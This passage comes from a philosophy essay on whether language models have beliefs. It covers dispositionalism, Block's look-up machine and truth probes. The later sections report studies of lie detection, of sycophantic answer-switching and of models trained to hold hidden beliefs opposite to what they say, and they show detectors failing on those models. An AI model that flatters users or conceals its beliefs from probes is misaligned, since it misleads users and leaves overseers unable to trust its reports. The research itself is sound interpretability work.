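Moore and Botterill support the last two explanations with the example of blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet steer round obstacles there. Some information can evidently guide behaviour without reaching consciousness.

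These explanations are useful because they suggest different remedies. A hint should help someone who can't recall Konstantin's name, whereas Ben already knows about the closure and may need a note on the steering wheel. But Moore and Botterill go too far when they say that dispositionalism neglects such differences. In his 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel lists eight patterns of partial match, including partial forgetting, self-deception and knowledge confined to a practical skill. He invites research into their causes and denies only that finding the cause would reveal what the person *really* believed.

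Moore and Botterill largely agree with him about that. They say that having a representation of P does not settle whether a person believes P, because the representation may operate rarely or affect only one part of the mind. They add that representationalism needs no general rule about how widely the representation must operate. This answers the charge that representationalists must always give a yes or no answer about whether someone believes P, but it makes their standard for belief as vague as Schwitzgebel's. In-between cases therefore give little reason to prefer one theory over the other.

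Moore and Botterill also reject the comparison with personality traits. A short temper shows itself in a definite way, but believing that it is 6.30 a.m. makes one person snuggle under the duvet and another leap out of bed. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena hardly shows itself at all, except in answers to questions. This is a version of the objection that no belief has behaviour of its own, and it shows that the effects of a belief depend more on the person's other mental states than the effects of a trait do. But Schwitzgebel's defence of vagueness requires only that a word can be useful even if it has several components and no exact threshold, which is as true of "healthy" as of "hot-tempered".

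### A worked example

An example with invented scores shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Suppose we want to know whether a museum's chatbot has the belief* that the museum is closed on Mondays. We write test prompts for each of Schwitzgebel's five conditions and record how often the chatbot does what the condition requires.

| Condition | Score | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
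| Says that the museum is closed on Mondays when asked | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mentions it where relevant | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Avoids denying it or claiming not to know | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Draws conclusions from it, as when planning a visit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Keeps to it unless it receives contrary evidence | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.73** | **0.62** |

With equal weights, the average is 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.73. With the unequal weights, it is 0.1 × (0.95 + 0.8 + 0.9) + 0.35 × (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.615. If the threshold is 0.7, the chatbot has the belief* on the first calculation and lacks it on the second, though its dispositions are the same. It would have the belief* on both calculations if the threshold were 0.6, and on neither if it were 0.75.

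Averaging is also a choice, and it lets a high score on one condition make up for a low score on another. Someone might instead require at least 0.5 on every condition. The chatbot would then fail regardless of the weights, because it so often sends people to the museum on a Monday.

However, the weights matter this much only because the scores are so far apart. A weighted average always lies between the lowest score and the highest, so if all five had been between 0.85 and 0.95, the chatbot would have passed the threshold of 0.7 whatever the weights. The weighting problem is therefore serious only when some of a believer's dispositions fit the belief much better than others.

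### Whether a purpose can fix the weights

Schwitzgebel calls the imprecision of his conditions "a feature, not a bug", and says that an ascription of belief* need only be good enough for the purposes at hand. A visitor deciding whether to come on Monday cares mostly about the first and third conditions, and the chatbot does well on those. A tour operator who uses the chatbot to write itineraries cares more about whether it draws conclusions and keeps to them, so she has reason to prefer something like the unequal weights.

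She can tell from her purpose which conditions should count for more, but not how much more. Suppose she gives the last two conditions equal weight and divides the rest equally among the first three. If all five counted equally, the last two would have 40% of the total weight. The average falls below 0.7 once they have more than about 48%. If she says only that she cares more about the itineraries, we can't tell whether she gives the last two conditions more than that.

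A more exact purpose would settle what she should do. If checking an itinerary costs her £2 and sending a group to a closed museum costs £100, she should skip the check only if the chance of that mistake is below 2%. Since the chatbot scores 0.4 for drawing conclusions, she should check any itinerary that includes a Monday. She can decide this without using the average or the word "belief". A purpose exact enough to fix the weights may therefore make the summary unnecessary.

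The summary is still useful to people who have several purposes or don't yet know what they will need from the chatbot. For example, you can tell a new colleague who might use the chatbot for anything that it believes* the museum is closed on Mondays. But this works best if the chatbot's scores are close together, since otherwise the colleague will expect too much of it in some tasks.

Schwitzgebel argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that belief should track how someone lives, which supplies a more general purpose. Given that purpose, conduct would count for more than what someone endorses on reflection, though this doesn't yield exact weights either.

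Some questions about belief also seem to need an answer that does not depend on who is asking. Smolin and Wilder note that deceiving someone means *knowingly* misleading them. If a museum's chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that the museum is open on Monday, it has deceived her only if it believed otherwise. The museum could weigh the chatbot's dispositions so that it had no belief and merely made a mistake, while an angry visitor could weigh them so that it lied. It would be better to look at the particular conversation. If the chatbot had just arranged a delivery for Monday because no visitors would be there, the charge of deception would be much stronger. Without such evidence, the chatbot's statement may be neither clearly a lie nor clearly an honest mistake.

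### Language models since March 2025

Schwitzgebel found many mixed cases when he applied belief* to the models of March 2025. Besides the muddled answers about waffles and the periodic table, he complained that models made things up too often and that users could easily get them to say something and then retract it. If most of a model's apparent beliefs were like this, the weighting problem would arise almost everywhere.

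Smolin and Wilder's 2026 study predicted a model's answers from a single number, its apparent degree of belief. This method would fail for a model that resembled Juliet, because the model's statements would suggest a different belief from its choices. For the most capable models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra, the number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in held-out answers. On these questions, a strong model is much more like someone who is 60% confident than like Juliet.

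The strong models' choices also depended more sharply on their inferred degree of belief. As a weaker model's degree of belief rose, it became more likely to act, but only erratically. The strongest models nearly always acted when their degree of belief was above a certain level and rarely acted when it was below. For such a model, it matters relatively little whether we give more weight to its statements or its choices. The evidence comes from one-off decisions, so it may not extend to long tasks.

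A trained model's degree of belief can still be less settled than it is within one conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that when Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 gave probabilities for a single case, about half of the variation depended on which of several samples of reasoning came first. Once a conversation contains some reasoning, the model's degree of belief is steadier. Rowbottom's idea of a degree of belief that changes with context fits the trained model rather well.

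It is also unclear how often a model must get something right over repeated trials to do so "consistently", as Schwitzgebel's first condition requires. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They grouped the prompts into families of four closely related tasks. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to succeed on every try at every task in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

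Each of these models could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but occasionally lapsed. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, and ten in a row only 74% of the time. A user with a single question might reasonably count 97% as consistent, but Kelly and colleagues point out that many automated workflows need much higher reliability. The purpose helps to set the threshold here, because we can work out how reliable each step must be from the number of steps and how bad a failure would be.

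The results probably make models look less stable than they are on ordinary matters of fact. The researchers built each family around a prompt that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A model that miscounts mugs may have misread the picture, which is weak evidence about how firmly it holds that Paris is the capital of France. If it counts four mugs in one conversation and five in the next, it may have a definite belief* about the number in each conversation, with one of the two beliefs* false. Whether the *trained model* has the belief* that there are four depends on how often it would say so and on whether we want to ask it once or a thousand times.

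## Whether inner structure matters to belief

Representationalists raise a more basic objection than those above, that dispositions are only the effects of belief. On their view, a woman goes to the fridge for a beer because of some state inside her, and a theory that lists only what she tends to do leaves out the belief itself. Most dispositionalists agree that something inside her explains what she does, but they deny that it has to be of any particular kind for her to count as believing there is beer in the fridge.

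### Opium and magnets

In a comedy by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a *virtus dormitiva*, Latin for a power to put people to sleep. Geach compared this with Ryle's remark that a glass broke because it was brittle. If brittleness is only a tendency to break, the remark seems equally empty, and so does saying that a woman went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it.

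Place replies that the doctor's mistake was to explain a general tendency by renaming it. If the question had been why one particular patient fell asleep, "He took opium, which tends to put people to sleep" would have been a good answer, because it explains a single event by a law. It also rules out the possibility that the patient was merely tired. In the same way, the woman's belief explains why she went to the fridge this time, when she might have gone to fetch milk instead. The belief does not explain why she has the tendencies that make it up, but Place thinks Ryle left that question to scientists.

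Geach also imagined someone advising a physicist to stop looking for an actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, and to say only that they would behave differently in certain tests. The physicist would rightly be impatient. Place thinks this comparison is unfair to what Ryle published. But Price had written that some mental dispositions might be "ultimate", with nothing underlying them, and a colleague recalled Ryle agreeing. Geach replied drily that, in that case, scientists who look for underlying differences might succeed only by luck.

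Armstrong held that dispositions cause their manifestations, so a disposition must be a real state of a thing before anything triggers it. He identified the brittleness of glass with its molecular structure, and a belief with a brain state apt to cause certain behaviour. Place agreed that a disposition is a real state and a cause, but he thought the structure produces the disposition and is not identical to it, just as an engine's parts give it its horsepower. A petrol engine and an electric motor can have the same horsepower with hardly any parts in common.

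Even if Armstrong is right, his argument shows only that a believer must have *some* inner state that produces her behaviour. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he finds it plausible that dispositions have inner bases. A critic who wants to refute him has to show that belief requires a specific kind of inner state.

### Beliefs as stored representations

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that inner structure matters to belief. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. Like a sentence, such a representation has parts that can recur in others, so the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a part that stands for tigers. Someone who hopes or doubts that tigers have stripes uses the same representation as someone who believes it. The relation counts as belief because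 of the psychological laws under which people acquire, store and change such representations, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect experiments to reveal these laws.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely on findings from several parts of psychology. In a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s, people told to pick out the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both groups had to make the same pile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the structure of what each group believed about the task, since only the second group's belief contains negations.

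Another experiment suggests that people draw some inferences automatically. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When the experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice it consciously, participants responded more readily to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond more readily to a 3. One would expect this if the mind applies a rule to the form of a stored sentence, because the 8 follows from the 3 and not the other way round.

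Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum rely most on evidence about how beliefs change. In a study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, participants spent a long time turning knobs and then agreed to tell the next participant that this had been fun. Those paid $1 for the lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 justified the lie, whereas those paid $1 had to reconcile it with their belief that they were decent people, and did so by coming to believe that the task had been fun. On this account, conflict between beliefs is unpleasant, and people reduce it in whatever way is easiest. That seems to require beliefs to be separate states that can conflict with and displace one another.

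A dispositionalist can accept all these results. She can say that the two groups of card-sorters had different beliefs because their dispositions differed, including how quickly they would sort. She can add discomfort at contrary evidence to the stereotype for believing. She can also accept that structured representations explain why people have these dispositions, as long as she doesn't identify the belief with the representation. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel allows that an internal representation of P might turn out to be present whenever someone believes P. He compares this to discovering that every extravert has a switch in the brain set to "E". The switch would explain why extraverts talk so much at parties, but extraversion would not consist in having the switch set that way.

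Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this concedes so much that dispositionalism no longer has a point. They argue that if representations explain the central facts about belief, we have the same scientific reason to say that beliefs *are* representations as we have to accept any other successful explanation. This argument works for terms such as "gold", which people use for whatever underlies the familiar yellow metal, but it works poorly for "poisonous". Cyanide and arsenic kill in different ways, and discovering how cyanide works did not show that only cyanide was poisonous. The dispute therefore depends on which kind of word "belief" is, and the card-sorting results cannot settle that.

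Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's objection from the sleeper effect also fails. In this effect, people reject a claim from a source they distrust, then find it more convincing some weeks later. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear why a disposition should grow stronger when nobody exercises it. But a disposition can grow stronger because the structure underlying it changes, as when rubber left in a drawer grows brittle without anyone stretching it. A dispositionalist who accepts inner bases can say that something in the reader has changed too, since the reader may have forgotten where the claim came from.

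Defining belief by the laws psychologists find in the laboratory can also have odd results. Mandelbaum holds that when someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you believe it, even after you have rejected it as obviously false, because the representation is stored and starts to affect your thinking. On this view, you also believe that dogs are not made of paper. It seems more natural to say, with Schwitzgebel, that you have stored conflicting representations and believe only one of them.

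### Aliens with different insides

Schwitzgebel imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees. It recoils and, in its own language, describes them with a word it uses for things that disgust it. It would never buy a pair, except perhaps as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Its thoughts and feelings follow the same pattern as ours, but its internal design is as different from ours as that pattern allows. Most people would say that it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. A second creature might have an internal design very like ours but no tendency to avoid dungarees, criticise them or feel anything about them, even though nothing is holding it back. It seems wrong to say that this creature finds them hideous.

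Someone who insists that belief requires human architecture could say that the alien, like Schwitzgebel's character Jordan, has only "schmelief". Schwitzgebel calls what believers and schmelievers share "lululief". He points out that we would have to use that word for every new acquaintance, since we seldom know how anyone works inside.

The alien causes more trouble for some representationalists than for others. Fodor's followers could count it as a believer if it stored sentences, even in a format unlike anything in a human brain. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's laws are more restrictive. Suppose the alien feels no discomfort when it learns that it was wrong, never comes to like a tedious task more to justify lying about it, and changes its mind when the evidence changes. On a strict reading of their theory, it would have no beliefs, even though it responds to evidence more sensibly than we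 do. They could reply that the laws identify belief only in humans, but they would then need another account of what human and alien believers share.

### The puzzle of counting beliefs

Schwitzgebel's other main argument is that what he calls industrial-strength representationalism raises questions that have no sensible answer. According to *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), his excerpt from "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!", this view holds that a believer normally has a stored representation with exactly the content she believes, that this representation is either there or not, and that rational actions result when specific representations of this sort interact.

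Cynthia, in his example, believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She can't have a separate representation for each. Even without the large numbers, her beliefs about the beer can vary in at least nine ways, such as by its brand, price, location and container. If each has ten possible values, there are a billion slightly different propositions for her to believe. Storing 1% of them would take ten million representations.

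The usual solution is to distinguish core beliefs, which Cynthia stores, from tacit beliefs, which she could quickly derive from them. She might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. But this counts too many things as tacit beliefs. Most people who learn that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, since 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but they did not seem to believe this before they did the sum.

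It is also unclear how to find out which beliefs are core. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring how long people take to answer, since retrieving something should normally be faster than inferring it. They admit that the test is imperfect, because recalling an old password may take longer than drawing an obvious conclusion. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate storage from everything else that affects how quickly people answer. He also argues that representationalists face a similar question about action. When Cynthia gets up for a beer, they have to say whether the representation that made her get up was about beer in the fridge, Lucky Lager in the door, or both.

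Questions about what is stored and what is worked out sometimes have answers. If a grocery app has a record that contains the number 4, its programmer can say that it stores "four bottles" and works out "fewer than five" when someone asks. But Cynthia's example shows that we do not care about this difference when we ascribe beliefs. Nobody would say that she believes there are four bottles but merely "tacitly" believes there are fewer than five. So even if psychologists found out exactly what she stores, they would not have a list of her beliefs.

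Dispositionalists must also explain whether someone who knows the rule for divisibility by 3 believes that 112 is not divisible by 3. She is disposed to say so if someone asks and gives her a moment. Dispositionalists can answer that she has only a small part of the relevant stereotype, because she would not mention the fact unprompted or notice at once if someone contradicted it. That puts her near the border of believing, which seems about right and fits a theory that allows in-between cases.

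### Block's look-up machine

If only dispositions mattered, it would make no difference how a machine produced its replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine meant to show that it does make a difference. He is writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but the example applies equally to belief.

The machine holds typed conversations that last up to an hour. There are only so many strings of sentences that anyone could type in that time, so the set of all such strings is finite, though unimaginably large. Programmers go through it and keep every string that reads as a conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To make the replies convincing, they imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. They record all the strings they keep. The machine then works as follows:

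1. The user types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The user types C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine will respond sensibly to anything anyone types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but once we know his method, we can't judge from them how well he can play.

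Suppose Aunt Bertha has a cat called Monty. The machine says so when asked, objects if the user calls the cat Morris, and expresses alarm if told that Monty has been run over, asking who is looking after him. It seems to have all the outward dispositions of someone who believes that the cat is called Monty. But nothing in the machine connects these replies. If someone changed "Monty" to "Morris" at one place on the tape, the machine would say "Morris" at that point in that conversation and "Monty" in every other conversation. Programmers wrote each reply, and the replies fit together because of what the programmers had in mind.

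Requiring bodily action doesn't avoid the problem. Block argues that an intelligent creature's senses could work like a film camera that records only black and white dots. Such a camera can produce only finitely many films of a given length, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. A robot that consulted the list would walk, cook and flinch like a person.

The tape is also awkward for representationalists. It contains the sentence "My cat is called Monty" a vast number of times, so the machine stores representations with that content. If it nonetheless believes nothing, then storing a sentence is not enough for belief. Fodor would agree, since the sentences on the tape never combine to produce a new one. Block's example therefore gives clearer support to the view that the process behind the behaviour matters than to any theory about what believers store.

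### What a dispositionalist can say about the machine

Nobody could build the machine. If the user could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, and the programmers wrote one reply to each, a conversation of twenty turns would require 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, final replies, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But a theory of what belief *is* should hold for imaginary cases too, and Schwitzgebel accepts this standard. He notes that, on purely behavioural theories, a being made of solid balsa wood would find plaid dungarees hideous if it always behaved as though it did.

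Schwitzgebel can also answer from his own theory that if the machine has no experiences, it lacks the phenomenal part of the stereotype and is at best in between believing and not believing. This verdict is roughly right, but the reason for it is doubtful, because learning about the tape makes us reluctant to credit the machine with beliefs whether or not we have thought about consciousness. Anyone who leaves experience out of their account of belief, as Marcus did, cannot give this answer. The answer also still allows the machine to have the belief* that the cat is called Monty. Schwitzgebel might not mind that, since we could predict the machine's replies very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha.

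A dispositionalist might instead say that the machine never *infers* anything, and so lacks the cognitive dispositions that go with belief. That seems true, but a superficialist will find it hard to say why. The machine goes from "Monty has been run over" to a question about the vet, just as a person who had drawn a conclusion would. To explain why this isn't an inference, we have to mention how the machine got from the statement to the question.

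The boldest reply is that the machine does have beliefs, and that we resist saying so only because its method looks so unlike ours. Suppose scientists discovered that human brains work by looking up stored replies. A dispositionalist can point out that we would surely not conclude that nobody had ever believed anything. Block admits that he is unsure about the parallel question for intelligence. He suggests that the word "intelligence" might refer to whatever processing humans actually use, in which case such a discovery would require him to count his machine as intelligent. But he adds that this would not show that the machine is intelligent as things are, just as an atheist can grant that God would exist if the atheist turned out to be God, without granting that God exists.

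A smaller concession seems better. A dispositionalist could say that a believer needs the right dispositions, and that they must not come from a list of replies someone else has thought up. Block similarly insists only that at least one kind of process, the one in his machine, can't produce intelligent behaviour. He imagines Martians who behave as we do, trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds process information differently, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. The dispositionalist would have to give up the claim that inner workings never matter, but she could still treat Schwitzgebel's alien as a believer and would not have to count Cynthia's representations.

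This amendment has vague boundaries. Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, perhaps because it applies no general principles of learning or problem-solving, and he admits that he cannot say much more. But he thinks we can judge that the machine isn't intelligent without having a theory of intelligence, just as we can know that a paper clip isn't alive without having a theory of life.

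### How a language model differs from the machine

A language model resembles Block's machine in several ways. Both take the whole conversation so far as input and choose partly at random how to continue it. Neither the machine's tape nor the model's weights change during the conversation. Both depend heavily on what people have written. One could in principle describe either with an enormous table of conversations and replies.

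But Block's machine looks up its replies in such a table, and a language model cannot, because the table would not fit in its weights. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights. If it stored even the 10⁶⁰ replies in the simplified example above, each weight would have to hold more than 10⁴⁹ of them. The model must instead compute its replies, using the same weights for a huge variety of conversations. If a user asks how to get a harmonium across a frozen canal, the model will probably give advice that no one has ever written down, and no programmer deserves the credit for thinking of it.

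Being small is not enough by itself. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, which imitated a psychotherapist by spotting key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, but anyone who set out to test it soon exposed it. A language model is limited in size and replies sensibly on almost every subject, and neither a list of replies nor a few keyword tricks could achieve both.

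Some of a model's output may still come from something like lookup, as when it completes "Twinkle, twinkle" or can use a fact in only one direction. So the comparison with Block's machine can fit one topic and not another, depending on how far the model's replies on that topic come from separate sources, like the entries on the machine's tape.

All that dispositionalists who accept the amendment need to know about the model's inner structure is that its dispositions do not come from a list of ready-made replies, but representationalists need to know more. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, write that only philosophers who were dispositionalist enough about belief used to count thermostats and chess computers as literal believers. They think language models could qualify on a wider range of theories if the models represent things in sufficiently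 complex ways. The size of a model's weights can't show whether it represents things this way, because a system can compute its replies without containing anything that plays the role of a belief.

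## What evidence from inside language models shows

Researchers have looked inside language models for something that plays the role of a belief. They use truth probes, which are simple classifiers meant to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Sometimes a probe classifies a statement as true while the model denies it. This might seem to show that the model believes the statement despite its denial, and that dispositionalists are wrong to look for belief in dispositions rather than internal states.

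### How to build a truth probe

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and alters the list at every stage of its computation, or layer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. Researchers build a probe as follows:

1. They collect uncontroversial statements and label each one true or false. For example, "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true and "Rome is the name of a country" is false.
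2. They run each statement through the model and record the list for one of its last tokens at a chosen layer. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a list from the start of the statement could not reflect the whole of it.
3. They find the weights, one for each number in the list, that best separate the true statements from the false ones.
4. They test the probe on a topic that they left out of the training.
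5. They alter the model's activity along the direction that the weights define, and check whether its output changes.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the third step. They subtract the average list μ from the recorded list h, multiply each remaining number by its weight, add up the results, and turn the total into a probability that the statement is true:

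> p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a list had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5 after subtracting the average, and the weights were 2 and −1. The total would be 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, which gives a probability of about 0.92. The weights w define the "truth direction". The further a list lies along it, the higher the probe's probability that the statement is true.

The fifth step matters because activity can correlate with something the model doesn't use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes an intervention on a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers changed the activity that encoded a black tile on a certain square so that it encoded a white one, and the model then made moves that suited a white tile.

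### Early results and early failures

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without labels. They turned each yes–no question into two statements, one for each answer, and used the fact that exactly one of them must be true. If p⁺ is the probability that the probe gives to "yes" and p⁻ the probability it gives to "no", they looked for the direction that made this sum as small as possible:

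> (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 score 0.25.

On average, the probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by showing them a series of wrong answers first. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that the model still encoded the right answers.

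In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that truth directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures. The same year, Liu and colleagues studied disagreements between probes and models' answers in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Only a few looked like deception, and most seemed to arise because the probe's reading and the model's answer came from different routes through the network. A disagreement may therefore show only that a model contains two estimates and doesn't use one of them in its answer.

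The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that a change as simple as adding "not" to a statement could make probes fail. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements on six topics and tested them on scientific facts. A probe that read the last layer was right 82.6% of the time. When they negated these facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

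They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Adding more negations might fix this, but other properties would be harder to separate from truth. For example, nearly every uncontroversial truth is also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe it.

### What probes can read in 2026

How well probes handle negation depends partly on which layer they read. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and these were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers, they classified nearly all negated statements wrongly. One would expect this if activity in those layers reflects whether Paris and France go together, but not yet the effect of "not". By the middle layers, the probes handled both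 kinds of statement. The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers.

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts. For arithmetic, or for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, a usable direction appears only in later layers. Probes generalise much less well when a statement takes several steps to check.

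Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional (for example, that Frodo carried the One Ring). They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and did well on the others. But the probes scored about 0.55 on what the researchers call sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its original answer to a science question and adopts the user's.

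A probe trained on all the kinds of case together did well on every one. So a general truth direction exists, but researchers may miss it if they don't already have examples of the kind of falsehood they want to catch.

The sycophantic answers are less clearly lies. The user in these prompts might claim to have a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, which is some evidence that the user is right. A model that changes its answer may be flattering the user or deferring to an apparent expert. We could find out more by asking it to use the answer in another problem after the user has left the conversation.

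### Encodings that follow the conversation

If a truth direction recorded a model's settled opinions, it should give the same reading whatever role the model plays. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They first told the model that it was "opposite day", and both its answers and the reading reversed. To rule out a direction that merely tracked the expected answer, they then trained a new probe that gave the correct reading on opposite day too.

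They then replayed a conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe's readings for basic science questions hardly changed, but its readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. The model's answers changed similarly. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly before the conversation and none after it, but still got 95% of the general questions right. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories, which the model had less reason to treat as its own opinions, had much less effect.

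Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. A dispositionalist can agree, since a role that reverses with every turn lacks the stability of a belief. But the truth direction followed the role, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use that direction to find what the model believes apart from the role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same character's prompt.

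In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to create models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say by training 13 models to have hidden beliefs. Cooney confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to new tasks. Across 31 models that were merely told to lie, lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the written reasoning was still 82% accurate, partly because Cooney had selected models whose hidden beliefs showed in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

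### Whether models use what probes read

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether Llama 3.1 8B uses different truth directions, Ying and colleagues pushed its activity along them while it answered factual questions. They measured the change in log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer). Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference slightly, by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction, which was the best candidate for a single mark of truth, lowered the difference slightly, by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

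Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a sharper contrast in Minerva 7B, an Italian model. They planted falsehoods about 25 facts in questions about something else, much as one might ask which river runs through Rome, the capital of Spain. The model accepted 18 of these falsehoods, but only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood outright and then asked for the truth.

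Davide and Collovà then looked at 25 cases in which the model had repeated a falsehood although the right word was still detectable in its activity. Removing the direction for the false word restored the right answer in 11 cases. They had also trained a truth probe, which was 77% accurate, but removing its direction restored the right answer in none. They conclude that a model can contain information that a probe can read but that does not control what the model says. The test doesn't establish this, because if a model does use a truth direction, removing it should make the model *worse* at telling truth from falsehood, so we shouldn't expect right answers to return. A better test would check whether removing the direction causes errors on questions that the model normally gets right.

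### Four conditions for a belief-like encoding

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an encoding should meet before we treat it as a belief.

- **Accuracy.** The encoding should be mostly right about things the model ought to know. Researchers can test this only where they know the truth themselves, so questions such as whether people have free will are no use.
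- **Coherence.** It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it should handle "not" and "and" correctly. But "most Westerners believe this" also comes close to meeting this condition.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the encoding when it produces text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true and altering its activity to make a true statement look false, or the reverse. If the model's answers get systematically worse, it was probably using the encoding.

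By these standards, truth directions as of 2026 do well on accuracy for simple facts, and those in the middle layers remain accurate when statements are negated. They do less well on uniformity because they can change with the task and the conversation. There is also only weak evidence that models use them.

A dispositionalist has no reason to accept uniformity as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic and grant that many accounts of belief require no inner representation. They think models' behaviour offers too little evidence because models have no bodies and do no long-term planning, so they look inside the models. That reason has weakened since 2024 because language agents now carry out long tasks with tools.

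Chalmers calls his larger project propositional interpretability. It aims to explain a model's workings in terms of attitudes to propositions. A list of active concepts is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Ideally, researchers would build a "thought log" that recorded a system's goals and judgments as they arose. During a game of chess, it might record the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move would probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

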